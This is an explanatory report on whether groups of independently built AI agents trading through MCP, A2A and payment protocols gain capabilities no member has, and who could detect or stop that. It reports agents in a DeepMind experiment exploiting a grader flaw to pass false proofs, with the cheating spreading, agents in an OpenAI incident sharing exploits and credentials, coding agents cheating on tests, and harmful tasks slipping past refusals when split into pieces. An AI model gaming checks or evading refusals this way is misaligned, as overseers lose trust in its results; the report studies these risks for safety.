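# Who detects and halts capabilities that emerge when independently built AI agents work together?

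## What is an open marketplace of AI agents?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly plans a step, acts through software tools and observes the result. In an open marketplace of AI agents, agents with different owners can find, use and pay one another, and no single party admits and governs them all. Two public standards now provide most of the technical infrastructure, one for connecting agents to tools and one for connecting agents to each other. The safety concern is that a group of agents formed this way may be able to do something that none of its members can do alone and that no developer tested for. It is unclear who would be responsible for noticing this, or who could stop it.

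Suppose a café chain asks an AI purchasing agent to buy forty commercial dishwashers. The agent searches a public registry of tools and agents and finds a price-comparison tool from a firm the chain has never dealt with. The tool returns three offers, two of them from abroad. To compare these with the domestic offer, the agent needs the cost of freight and customs, so it finds a freight broker's agent and pays it a small fee to work this out. The broker's agent may call tools of its own or pass the customs question to another agent.

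No company has a record of the whole exchange. The café chain can log what its agent sent and received. The comparison firm has a record of one query, the broker knows that somebody wanted a freight quote for dishwashers, and the payment service knows that one account paid another. If different companies supply the language models inside the two agents, each company processes one side of the conversation.

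This report calls the person or organisation an agent acts for its *principal*, here the café chain. The *deployer* puts the agent to work and sets its permissions, and the *model provider* trains or serves the language model inside it. A *marketplace operator*, where there is one, runs the listing, matching or payment service. One company can fill several roles. For example, the café chain is both principal and deployer if it runs the purchasing agent itself. A *composed system* is the set of agents and tools that jointly carry out a task, whoever owns them, and a *delegation chain* is the sequence of agents the task passes through.

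The loop separates an agent from other uses of a language model. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) do not count a system without a loop as an agent. They also distinguish the model from the "harness", the software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back. The harness can include approval checkpoints, so it is a natural place for a deployer to make an agent pause.

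The problem changes when agents work for different principals. The café chain wants an accurate quote, while the broker wants to win the sale. Yet according to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), existing benchmarks evaluate an agent or a team of agents in one environment, working for one principal.

### Calling a tool through MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for how an agent discovers and calls tools and data sources. The *client* is the part of the agent's software that makes requests. The *server* is the program that offers tools, and in the example it belongs to the comparison firm. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, covers this exchange.

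The client requests a list of tools from the server. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which formally specifies the inputs the tool accepts. The comparison tool might have the description "compare current prices for kitchen equipment" and accept a product, a quantity and a country. The client passes these descriptions to the model, which picks a tool during the task, so no programmer needs to have chosen it in advance. The client then sends a call with the tool's name and inputs. The server runs the tool and returns a result, which can be text, an image, structured data or an error message that helps the model correct the call and try again. The client passes the result to the model, and the loop continues.

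Each side learns little about the other. The model chooses a tool based on a description that the tool's owner wrote. The server receives each request on its own, because Model Context Protocol (2026), in its revision of 28 July 2026, removed the opening handshake and the sessions that used to link a client's requests. Every request now carries the protocol version and the identity and capabilities of the client software. If a tool needs to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, the server issues an identifier and the model includes it in the next call. The comparison firm therefore receives a product, a quantity and a country. The request does not have to include what the purchase is for or which other tools the agent is using.

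### Delegating a task through A2A

A freight broker's agent makes its own plans, may take an hour over them and may come back with questions, whereas a comparison tool answers a query. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, is a standard that lets one agent discover another and delegate a task to it.

Discovery starts with an *Agent Card*, a machine-readable file that the broker publishes at a fixed address on its website. The card gives the agent's name, a description, a list of skills, the address for requests and any login method. The purchasing agent fetches the card, and its software passes the card's free text to the language model, as *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) describes. The model then decides, without human review, whether to use the advertised agent.

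*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, describes how the two agents communicate. The purchasing agent sends a *message* asking for a quote for freight and customs on forty dishwashers. The broker's agent can reply directly or, for longer work, open a *task* with an identifier and a state. A task begins as submitted and then working, can pause when the broker's agent needs more information or an authorisation, and ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The purchasing agent can check the state from time to time, hold a connection open for updates, or leave an address for notifications. The broker's agent returns the finished product, here the quote, as an *artifact*.

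A2A treats the agent at the other end as opaque. The café chain's side gets the card, the task identifier and the succession of states, but not the other agent's model, tools, memory or plan. This suits companies that want to cooperate without exposing their workings. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that it also makes debugging, verification and the assignment of liability harder. The difficulty grows with each further delegation. If the broker's agent hires a customs agent, which hires a translation agent, nothing in the protocol's design lets the café chain see either hire.

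The two standards work together. The broker's agent receives the job through A2A and may look up tariffs through MCP. The Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation, now hosts both protocols. A2A joined in August 2026, when the foundation had more than 250 members, up from fewer than 40 at its launch the previous December, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

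### What registries and payment services add

With MCP and A2A alone, an agent can use systems built by others only if it already has their addresses. Registries remove that limit by letting agents search for one another. A2A Project documentation describes a registry as a service that holds Agent Cards and answers queries such as "find agents with 'image-generation' skill". The protocol does not specify how agents get listed, so each registry's operator sets its own terms of admission.

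Tools are listed in an official MCP registry and many unofficial ones. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) identified 17 marketplaces, the largest of which, Baidu's, listed 45,340 servers. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of the official registry, found no tool definitions in any of the registry's 72,606 version records, because the registry's format has no place for them. An agent or person who wants to know what the listed tools can do has to look outside the registry.

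The timing of the search matters more for the composed system than the size of the directory. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft circulated among internet engineers, notes that an agent can look for tools and other agents before a task begins, or during the task when a need arises. AGNTCY (2026), a project that builds discovery infrastructure, supports such searches with shared indexes that agents query instead of loading every tool description into the model. When agents search during a task, the group forms as the work proceeds. Before the café chain's agent received two foreign offers, there was no reason to involve a freight broker, so there was no particular combination of agents to test.

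Payment services let strangers deal with each other without a standing account. The protocol x402 is named after 402 "Payment Required", a status code that web designers reserved long ago but hardly anyone used. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that a client pays for each request separately. The broker's server would answer the purchasing agent with the code and a price. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer a stablecoin, a digital token that tracks the dollar, and a third party called a facilitator verifies the payment and settles it on a public blockchain. The resulting entry looks the same as any other authorised transfer of that token, showing an amount and two addresses but not what the money bought.

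Google Cloud and PayPal are working on another route, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which adds payment authorisation to A2A. An agent advertises its support for AP2 through an extension in its Agent Card (*Anumati*, 2026).

### Three tiers of governance

The dishwasher purchase is at one end of a range that Reid and colleagues divide into three tiers, according to the minimum governance that any two interacting agents are both subject to.

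Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent. An insurer that runs its own claims pipeline, for example, can inspect, change or switch off any part of it. Under *federated governance*, several organisations bring agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, which they may negotiate or take from a platform. Each organisation controls only its own agents, and the shared rules cover interactions between them. Huawei's phones appear to fit this model, because app makers bring their own agents but Huawei decides how they connect. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), Huawei has made A2A the protocol between its assistant, Celia, and the agents inside apps, and Tencent's WeChat is among the first large apps to integrate.

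*Open environments* have no central authority. Participants may adopt shared standards voluntarily, and it is sensible to distrust a stranger's agent by default. The phrase "open marketplace" refers to this tier. A marketplace is federated if its operator vets every agent and can expel any of them, no matter how many companies trade there.

The tiers determine who can act. In the first, the deployer can apply every control. In the second, the deployer depends partly on the framework. In the third, no single party owns some of the necessary controls, and they exist only if enough participants build them together.

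### How much of this exists

Groups of agents deliberately set up to work together were still uncommon in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and concluded that "multi-agent coordination by design is rare". Within organisations, they had not yet seen a company intentionally link different agents across its business functions through explicit protocols. The main exception was software development, where a coding agent commonly starts several worker agents under the same owner. If firms seldom connect their own agents, they presumably connect them to other firms' agents even less often. Reid and colleagues based their conclusion on conversations, not a count, and call it a snapshot of a fast-moving market.

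A2A's backers describe more activity. The Agentic AI Foundation reports support from more than 150 organisations and production use in supply chains, finance and mobile platforms. However, declaring support takes little effort, and the announcement gives no volumes. The best independent check is a count that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues published in November 2026. They probed 36.1 million internet domains for an Agent Card at the standard address and found 310 valid ones, or about one domain in 116,000. The true number of A2A agents must be higher, because the count includes only cards with all the fields that version 1.0 requires, and a public probe cannot find agents listed only in a company's private registry. Even so, the number of A2A agents that an outside agent could find unaided looks very small.

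MCP's developers report close to half a billion downloads a month of their main software kits, presumably including a great many automated installations. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that the official registry grew from 16,548 servers on 14 July 2026 to 24,135 on 22 August. Over those weeks, servers available only as hosted services came to outnumber those that users can only install on their own machines. This shift matters for ownership because a call to a hosted server goes to a computer that somebody else usually controls. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, report that by 24 October the registry held 49,562 records, of which 31,326 had a remote address that a client could contact.

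A listing is weak evidence of use, though. When Wang and colleagues contacted a random 1,000 of those addresses again in November, 119 were unreachable and 275 refused access without credentials. Of the 549 whose protocol version could be identified, 73% supported only the older one, four months after the revision. Any safeguard that depends on a new protocol version will face the same lag.

Payment figures need even more careful interpretation. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced every x402 payment they could identify over 280 days to June 2026 on Base, a blockchain that carries much of this traffic. They found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million in total, an average of about 32 cents. In 21% of them, the money went from a wallet to itself or around a closed loop. In another 64%, both wallets belonged to the same linked cluster, which may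 be manipulation or a platform's internal bookkeeping. Independent trade was worth between $188,000 and $20.3 million. The lower figure counts only money shown to have reached an identified service. There were also few active sellers. About 25,000 listings led to 811 distinct recipients, and only 249 of those had ever earned ten dollars.

Trade between agents could still arrive quickly. The consultancy Deloitte reports that nearly 40% of business buyers already use agentic AI in purchasing and 24% of suppliers use agents in sales. Consultancy surveys tend to overstate adoption, and these figures do not show how often a buyer's agent deals with a seller's.

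Such meetings can happen without anyone planning them. Reid and colleagues hold that an organisation enters a tier by choosing to operate there, but they also warn of a case that does not fit this well. A company may build a customer-service agent for people to talk to, and a customer may send an agent instead, perhaps one based on the open-source personal agent OpenClaw. The company's system then includes an agent that the company did not invite and does not govern, and the company may still treat the whole system as its own.

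## When does a group of agents have a capability its members lack?

The term *emergent capability* is best kept for the ability of a composed system to reliably do a task that none of its members can do alone with the same resources. The condition about resources matters because groups of agents often outperform a single agent just by using more computing power and making more attempts. Adding another party's agent to a company's system therefore does not necessarily enable the system to do anything new.

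### A fair baseline

Suppose five agents debate a question for three rounds and beat one agent that answered once. The debate took about fifteen calls to a language model and the lone agent took one, so the extra calls may explain the whole result. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, separates the two effects. Let *p* be the group's success rate, *q* the rate of an agent that tries once, and *f* the best rate that the same models could reach with the group's resources if no agent ever read another's output. Then

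*p* − *q* = (*p* − *f*) + (*f* − *q*)

The second bracket is the gain from extra resources. Only the first comes from coordination, and it can be negative. In one set of comparisons that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a plain majority vote on the five answers the agents gave before debating 74.7%. Debate scored 4.5 points higher than a single answer but 3.2 points lower than the vote, so the debating itself reduced accuracy.

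Experimenters can rarely match a group's resources exactly to a lone agent's, because the two differ in money, time, attempts and tool calls at once. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore proposes an asymmetric rule. Experimenters can credit the group with a gain only if the baseline used at least as much of every resource they chose to match. They can rule out a gain if a baseline did equally well with no more of those resources than the group used.

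A sensible baseline gives the lone agent any tool that a member could ordinarily obtain, such as a program for running code, but not the data and permissions that its deployer withholds. If the lone agent also received every other member's passwords and private files, the comparison would leave out one of the main reasons to form a group.

In the dishwasher purchase, the two agents have only a convenient division of labour if the café chain's agent could have worked out the freight cost from public tariffs, given the computing time that the broker's agent used. If the answer depended on the broker's private contract rates, the agents have an emergent capability, though not a worrying one.

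### Four specialists and one task

Suppose a task needs four skills in sequence, and each of four agents succeeds 90% of the time at its own skill and 10% of the time at each of the others. An agent working alone finishes with probability 0.9 × 0.1³, or 0.09%. If each agent does the part it is good at, the group finishes with probability 0.9⁴, or 66%. If each of the three handoffs between agents also fails 5% of the time, the group still finishes 56% of the time. The comparison is roughly fair on effort, since the group and the lone agent each carry out four steps.

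A lone agent would need more than 900 complete attempts to match that 56%, and some way of recognising the attempt that worked. By contrast, if any one agent succeeds at a task 1% of the time, 500 agents trying independently will produce at least one success 99% of the time, but so will one agent that tries 500 times. Five hundred attempts may be a serious threat, but a developer can predict it from tests of a single agent. To find out what the four specialists can do, someone has to test them together.

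The example assumes that nobody can tell a good step from a bad one until the end. If agents can check each step and repeat it, the lone agent needs about ten tries at each of its three weak skills and finishes in 31 steps on average, against 4.4 for the specialists. The group then needs only about one-seventh as many steps, but the lone agent can do the task too. This supposes that its failures are random. If it lacks the knowledge, repetition will not help. So whether a group counts as having a new capability can depend on how easy the intermediate results are to check.

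### Where the extra ability comes from

The group in the example has the capability because its members have *complementary skills*. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) calls the result "mosaic intelligence" and shows why copies of one worker do not produce it. In its economic model, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. A team's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores in the two skills, a kind of average that is pulled toward the lower score. A single coder and a team of a dozen coders both have a competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at both skills, so its competence is 5.

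Imas and colleagues are writing about human specialists, whom they contrast with AI copies that share the same strengths and gaps. Agents in an open marketplace differ more than copies do because they come from different companies. Even agents built on the same model can differ. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues point out in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that developers tailor the software around a model to a particular field, sometimes at the expense of its performance in other fields.

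*Combined access* can give a group a new capability even when its members are equally skilled. If one agent can read a firm's files but can't send anything out, and another can send messages anywhere but can't read the files, together they can leak them. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) measured this for skills, the add-on packages that extend what an agent can do. Of 211,575 pairs in which each skill passed a security policy by itself, an automatic scanner flagged 22% as breaking the policy together. Human auditors judged only about 18% of the warnings valid, which suggests a true rate nearer 4%, still thousands of pairs.

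Information can combine in the same way, sometimes even when the separate pieces give no hint of the answer. Suppose three agents each hold a private 0 or 1, and the task is to say whether the total is odd. An agent that knows only two of the numbers has a 50% chance of being right, and it needs the third to be certain.

With a *shared memory of discoveries*, one agent can start where another stopped. The newsletter writer baronca, in *AI*, describes this pattern in a 2026 security incident at OpenAI, in which agents under evaluation left one another exploits and credentials on an improvised message board. Suppose a task has three obstacles, and an agent gets past each one on 10% of tries. Agents that always start from the beginning succeed on average once in a thousand attempts, so 500 attempts have a 39% chance of including a success. If each agent records the obstacles it clears, the group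 needs about 30 tries in all, but so would a lone agent that kept notes. Shared memory therefore passes the fair-baseline test only where time is short, or where different obstacles call for different skills or access.

A better *orchestrator*, the agent or program that divides a task and routes the parts, can give a group a new capability while every other member stays the same. In the earlier example of four specialists, ignoring handoff losses, the group succeeds 0.8% of the time if the orchestrator assigns each step at random and 45% of the time if it picks the right specialist nine times out of ten. Tests of each specialist would give identical results in both cases.

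In *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine*, Puelma Touzel (2026) finds a sharper version of this effect in a mathematical model. Simple agents play a game in which a pair does best if one goes ahead and the other gives way. Stable roles appear once a quantity that Puelma Touzel calls the loop gain exceeds one. The loop gain is the product of four factors: how long agents' identities persist, how well each agent processes signals, how faithfully the platform carries those signals, and how strong the shared conventions are. Because the factors multiply, a platform could cause stable roles to appear by improving its signalling alone. Taking turns in a game is very different from carrying out a real task, so the result is better evidence that a sudden change is possible than that it is likely.

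### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind think general ability may first appear in a network of agents that are not general themselves but have complementary skills and tools and delegate tasks to one another. They call this the *patchwork AGI hypothesis* and think it is a plausible alternative that most safety research overlooks. That research assumes that one developer will build AGI as a single system and can test it before release. AGI that emerged from a network might have no clear moment of arrival, and people might not recognise it immediately.

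Their example is a financial report. Agent A plans the work, B searches for news and company filings, C extracts the figures, D runs code to analyse trends, and A writes the summary. None of the four can produce the report alone. This is weak evidence of emergence, because a single agent with a search tool, a document parser and a code interpreter could probably do the whole job. The example better illustrates how companies might organise the work when the tools already belong to different owners.

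The economic argument is more persuasive. A frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy something cheaper that is good enough. This creates demand for many specialised agents and for routers that send each task to the right one. Tomašev and colleagues expect specialists to keep some price advantage even if frontier models become much cheaper. Progress would then consist largely of better routing, and AGI would be a "state of affairs" in an economy of agents.

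On this account, MCP and A2A matter a great deal, perhaps as much as the skills of individual agents, because they make those skills easy to find and combine. If connecting agents remains difficult, the network stays sparse and general ability arrives later or not at all. If connecting them becomes nearly effortless, the network could grow faster than anyone builds safeguards for it. General ability could emerge gradually, as skills accumulate, or suddenly, if someone introduces a much better orchestrator. It might not need a central orchestrator, since agents can find one another and buy the skills they lack.

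Much of this comes from *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), whose model, Comprehensive AI Services, treats AI as a growing collection of services that each perform bounded tasks. In workshop slides from the same year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler argues that AI can automate research and development, including the development of new AI services, because research and development is itself a bundle of tasks and produces AI systems that perform tasks. Drexler concludes that an economy that can produce a new service for any task already has general intelligence, whether or not any single system does.

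In a talk at EA Global, Drexler described agents as products of this technology rather than its centre. Tomašev and colleagues instead treat agents as central, and describe them delegating, trading and perhaps forming something like a firm. They say their contribution is to work out what that means for safety.

### Objections and replies

One strong general model might make the specialists unnecessary. A model that succeeded 87% of the time at all four skills in the example above would do slightly better than the team with its imperfect handoffs. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. When an agent summarises its information in a message, it can lose clues to the right answer but cannot add any. An agent with the full context should therefore do at least as well as several agents passing messages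 derived from that context. In the paper's experiments, a single agent matched or beat groups that had the same budget of text for reasoning. Tran and Kiela expect groups to become competitive when a context is so long or noisy that one agent uses it badly.

The proof assumes that one agent can have the full context. In an open marketplace it often cannot. A freight broker, for example, will not give its contract rates to every customer's agent. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that communication can add information only if members hold relevant evidence that the others lack. To benefit, the agents must also share that evidence and use it well. A strong general model could therefore reduce the advantage a group gets from complementary skills, but would have much less effect on the advantage it gets from combined access.

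Other replies defend specialisation. *Position* (2026) appeals to the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no single learner can be best at every possible task. This argument carries limited weight because the theorem averages over all possible problems, and people care about very few of them. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that much human intelligence is already a collection of narrow expertise, so an "archipelago" of expert systems should be called general intelligence. That may be a correct use of the term, but it doesn't make such a collection of systems more likely to arise.

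*From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that systems that are each as capable as a person could form organisations that achieve far more than any one of them, as people do. The argument about groups therefore does not depend on the members being weak. Running more copies would not make an individual system more intelligent. How the copies divide and coordinate their work is a separate question that stays open however good the individual model becomes.

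Poor coordination could also cancel the gains. If each handoff loses 5% of jobs, a delegation chain with twenty handoffs loses 64% of them. Imas and colleagues model this by giving each worker a coordination score *c*. Output per worker peaks at a team size of 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1, where 1.75 is a constant they chose for illustration. The best size is six for a score of 0.75 and about sixteen for 0.9. If *c* exceeds one, larger teams are always more productive. Imas and colleagues judge that current AI systems are still fairly poor at coordinating.

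Tomašev and colleagues reply that digital agents have advantages over human organisations. They can exchange information very quickly, they may be copies of a single model with the same objective, and one coordinator can communicate with all of them directly. But these advantages belong mostly to copies under one owner, which gain the least from pooling skills. Independently built agents have more to offer one another, but they coordinate through short messages and keep their memory and plans private. Groups of independently built agents may therefore have the most potential for emergent capabilities and also be the worst at realising it, at least until protocols and orchestrators improve.

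The last objection is that a human in the loop makes the claim trivial, because a network of agents that can hire people can do anything people can do. Tomašev and colleagues answer that it depends on what the people decide. If the agents set the objectives, coordinate the work and hire a person only for a narrow job, such as inspecting a warehouse, they would still call the system a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. This distinction will be hard to apply in practice, because every agent starts with a goal from some principal. A fair baseline, in which the lone agent can hire the same person, helps a little.

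### Why safety tests of the parts do not cover the whole

Spera (2026) proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that a group of agents can reach a capability that no member can reach alone. The proof is abstract, but as an illustration, let *u* be the ability to read a confidential file, *v* the ability to send data outside the company, and *f* a forbidden leak. Under one rule, *u* and *v* together produce *f*. An agent with only *u* or only *v* can never reach *f*, so it passes any test for *f*, but a group with both abilities can reach it. The failure requires a rule that combines abilities. If every ability led to the next one by itself, a group could reach only what some member could already reach, and testing the members would be enough.

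Spera concedes that the mathematics is simple and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. The frequency of "and" rules matters more, and Spera found them in 42.6% of 900 recorded runs in which AI systems used several tools. Most are harmless, such as needing both a flight and a hotel before issuing an itinerary.

Under the same framework, an analyst could screen groups by listing every minimal unsafe set, meaning a combination of abilities that is dangerous but becomes safe if any one of them is missing. A group is unsafe exactly when its pooled abilities contain one of these sets. Compiling the list is computationally hard in general, but checking a group against it is quick. The check requires knowing everything the members can do, however, and in an open marketplace no one does. There are also many groups to check. The servers listed in the official MCP registry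 in August 2026 could form about 291 million pairs, before counting larger groups or any agents.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, show that even a single agent cannot always be fully checked. An agent might run some program and, if that program ever finishes, run a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent is safe then means predicting whether the first program finishes, and computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no general method can do that. Strict limits on memory and running time make an answer possible in principle, but still impractical to compute in the worst case. These results rule out a universal safety certificate, though they do not show that ordinary agents are unpredictable. Franco and Gershenson add that certificates for individual agents would not cover the group.

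Splitting a task also removes the context that a refusal depends on. A model may refuse to write a program that steals passwords, yet agree to write a function that reads a file and, in a separate conversation, one that uploads data. Each answer is reasonable given the request. Franco and Gershenson cite an experiment in which models refused 88–96% of harmful tasks when given them whole, but only 6–17% when given them in pieces. This can happen in a delegation chain without anyone being malicious, because the chain's purpose is to divide tasks into pieces.

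Groups of agents are not inherently more dangerous than single models. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue that a system of deliberately limited specialists can be safer than one powerful model. For example, a company can keep private data, untrusted web content and outside communication in separate agents, and inspect what passes between them. The orchestrator needs limits too, since one with access to everything would recreate the single powerful system the design was meant to avoid. This approach requires a designer who decides which agents may be combined. Reid and colleagues warn of agent populations that acquire collective capabilities "no Principal sanctioned", and an open marketplace has no designer to prevent this.

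## What has been observed when agents work and trade together?

Most experiments with groups of agents have used agents owned by a single company, which are the easiest to study because the company can log every message and rerun the test with one thing changed. Even so, few experiments include a fair baseline. Without one, an experiment can show an *emergent behaviour*, a pattern in the group's actions that no one designed, but not that the group has an emergent capability.

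### Do groups find more than separate agents?

The largest apparent gain comes from a search for security flaws described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave 45 agents the same instruction to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they all shared a forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was new and valid. This swarm, running on Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws, while agents that worked separately, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21.

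The swarm also used much more computing, running for 27 million tokens (the word fragments a language model produces) while the separate agents ran for 6.5 million. If the separate agents had kept finding flaws at the same rate, they would have found about 87 on the swarm's budget, which would cut the swarm's lead from nearly thirteenfold to about threefold. Much of the remaining lead comes from flaws outside the core directories to which Anthropic had confined the separate agents. These made up roughly half of the swarm's total. Within those directories, the two methods seem to have used a similar number of tokens per flaw.

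The experiment doesn't establish or rule out a new capability. The swarm was free to search wherever flaws looked easiest to find, and Anthropic could have given separate agents the same freedom. It didn't run 45 agents with the same tokens and freedom but no forum, which would have tested whether working together made the difference. There are some signs that it mattered. The agents built tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic expects this sort of coordination to beat uncoordinated search in future. The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, and the swarm missed nine that the separate agents found. People defending software would probably benefit from using both methods.

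*From Solo to Social Learning* (2026) compares agents that can learn from their peers with agents that learn independently, using the same number of tokens for both. Each agent improves its own written procedures, and the social learners can also study those of their peers. Choosing a peer and interpreting its procedure uses tokens that the agent also needs for acting. The social learners did build on what their peers had learned, but as populations they did no better than the independent learners. The result is useful for open marketplaces, where learning from a stranger's agent would also take resources. The agents in the study decided for themselves when to learn from others, and a designer who scheduled the sharing might get better results.

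SwarmWorld, which Pal, Wang and Buehler of MIT released in August 2026, offers better evidence of a gain. Hundreds of initially identical agents share a simulated landscape, where they gather materials, build devices and write the programs that control them. The researchers then remove the agents and expose the devices to disturbances the agents had never encountered. The simulator decides whether a device works, so an agent can't earn credit by describing its work well. According to Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026), a summary of the research, the agents gradually became explorers, builders, caretakers and coordinators without anyone assigning those roles. When agents reused technology, they had usually come across a device in the landscape rather than heard about it from another agent.

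SwarmWorld compared its societies with isolated search, in which many agents work alone and the experimenters keep the best results. The societies produced a broader and more resilient collection of devices, but isolated search remained competitive for the single strongest device. Whether SwarmWorld shows a new capability therefore depends on whether the task is to make one excellent device, where a group adds little, or to maintain a varied stock of devices that survives shocks, where the society did better. SwarmWorld is a simulation with fixed materials and a fixed set of possible actions. All the agents started out the same, so it can't show what happens when agents bring different skills or private data.

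### When more agents do worse

*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, is the most systematic comparison of groups of agents with single agents. It keeps the instructions, tools and computing budget the same and varies only the model and how the agents are organised. It covers 260 configurations across six benchmarks, five forms of organisation and three families of models.

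An earlier version of the paper, released in December 2025 with 180 configurations, reported that the effect of adding agents depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, where agents can work on separate parts at once, a group with a central coordinator scored about 81% higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step changes the conditions for the next, every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse. The groups used part of their budget on messages, which left less for reasoning. Coordination also tended to stop helping once a single agent could succeed about 45% of the time.

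This threshold has been seen only in a handful of benchmarks, where all the agents in a group could be given the same material. It suggests that some of today's gains from teamwork will disappear as individual models improve. Gains that come from agents combining what each can access should last longer.

Anthropic saw another kind of failure when it asked swarms of up to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in twelve hours. In some runs the instructions assigned roles, and in others they made one agent chief executive, but this made little difference. All of the games were bad. They didn't run at human speed, and their interfaces would have baffled players.

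The models differed more in how their agents worked together. Programmers submit changes to a shared project as *pull requests*, which become part of the project when someone merges them. Swarms of 80 agents opened 876 pull requests when running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 980 on Claude Opus 4.6, but left most of them unmerged, often because the changes conflicted. Agents running on two later models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, merged most of their changes, but they avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only agents running on Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged their work. In Anthropic's measurements, coordination therefore improved from one generation of models to the next, but the swarms still did not produce a decent game.

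A simpler test is whether agents can combine what they know. In a *hidden profile* task, four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four favour the wrong candidate, while facts known to only one agent favour the right one. Over 400 episodes per model, groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, even though a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. The weaker groups tended to rely on facts everyone already knew, as human committees also do.

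Every group did worse than an agent that has all the facts. But in a marketplace there may be no such agent, and then the fairer comparison is with a group member that has only its own facts. That agent would presumably often choose wrongly, because the shared evidence is misleading. The Mythos 5 groups may therefore have had a small emergent capability from pooling information. This depends heavily on the model, since most of the groups had the necessary facts and failed to use them.

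### How cheating spread among DeepMind's mathematics agents

In 2026, Google DeepMind set up 100 agents to study how they would collaborate on mathematics. The agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and had 71 statements to prove, ranging from easy theorems to unsolved conjectures. They wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. They could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library, to which the system added every accepted proof. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that the organisers would detect it.

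The agents solved 37 of the problems in the first 57 minutes. Then one of them, prover-theta, found a flaw in the automatic grader that let it pass off a false proof as a real one. Its accepted submissions went into the library, where other agents studied them and copied the method. Within 27 minutes the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems. In *Import AI 472*, Clark likens this to a flash crash, a sudden collapse like the one in US share prices in 2010.

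Only 14% of the agents cheated. DeepMind classed 9% as exploiters, which used the flaw, and 5% as converts, which refused at first but later cheated. Another 24% objected in some way, and the remaining 62% never noticed. Some of the converts had seen false proofs accepted without penalty and concluded that the warning was a bluff. The contest rules gave them a further reason to cheat, because the first accepted proof closed a problem to everyone else. An honest agent could spend a long time on a real proof and then find the problem closed.

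The objectors acted without being told to. One audited the library and told three other agents what it had found. Another confirmed the flaw, declined to use it, posted a public warning and filed a bug report. Others demanded that the organisers cancel the false results, or proposed fixes to the grader. None of this stopped the cheating. The agents had no way to dispute a result or remove a false proof from the library, and nobody was reading the feedback channel that received their complaints during the run.

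This behaviour was emergent, but it gave the group no capability that prover-theta lacked. The group's mathematical ability didn't suddenly improve, and prover-theta had already found the exploit alone. The shared library added speed and made the fraud visible, so without it there would have been less cheating but also fewer objections. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, which makes a fluke unlikely. However, all of the agents used one model, and the percentages come from a contest whose rules rewarded haste.

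Evidence from software development suggests that seeing a cheat accepted influences agents more than the cheat's presence does. *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) cites a Harvard preprint in which 94% of agents cheated once they had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. Mawer planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran the coding agent Claude Code on it 200 times. The agent never copied or removed the cheat. Mawer concludes that cheating spreads through the rules for accepting work rather than through the code. Only one developer tested one product, but the result is consistent with the DeepMind case, where the agents that changed course did so after seeing the grader accept false proofs.

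### Herding and conflict

Agents built on the same model tend to make the same choices, and a habit that is harmless in one agent can make a whole system fail when many agents share it. In one of Anthropic's tests, 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same time gave their branch of the project the same name. In another, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded the system with automatic requests, and in one run it received 2.4 million requests and accepted only 117 jobs.

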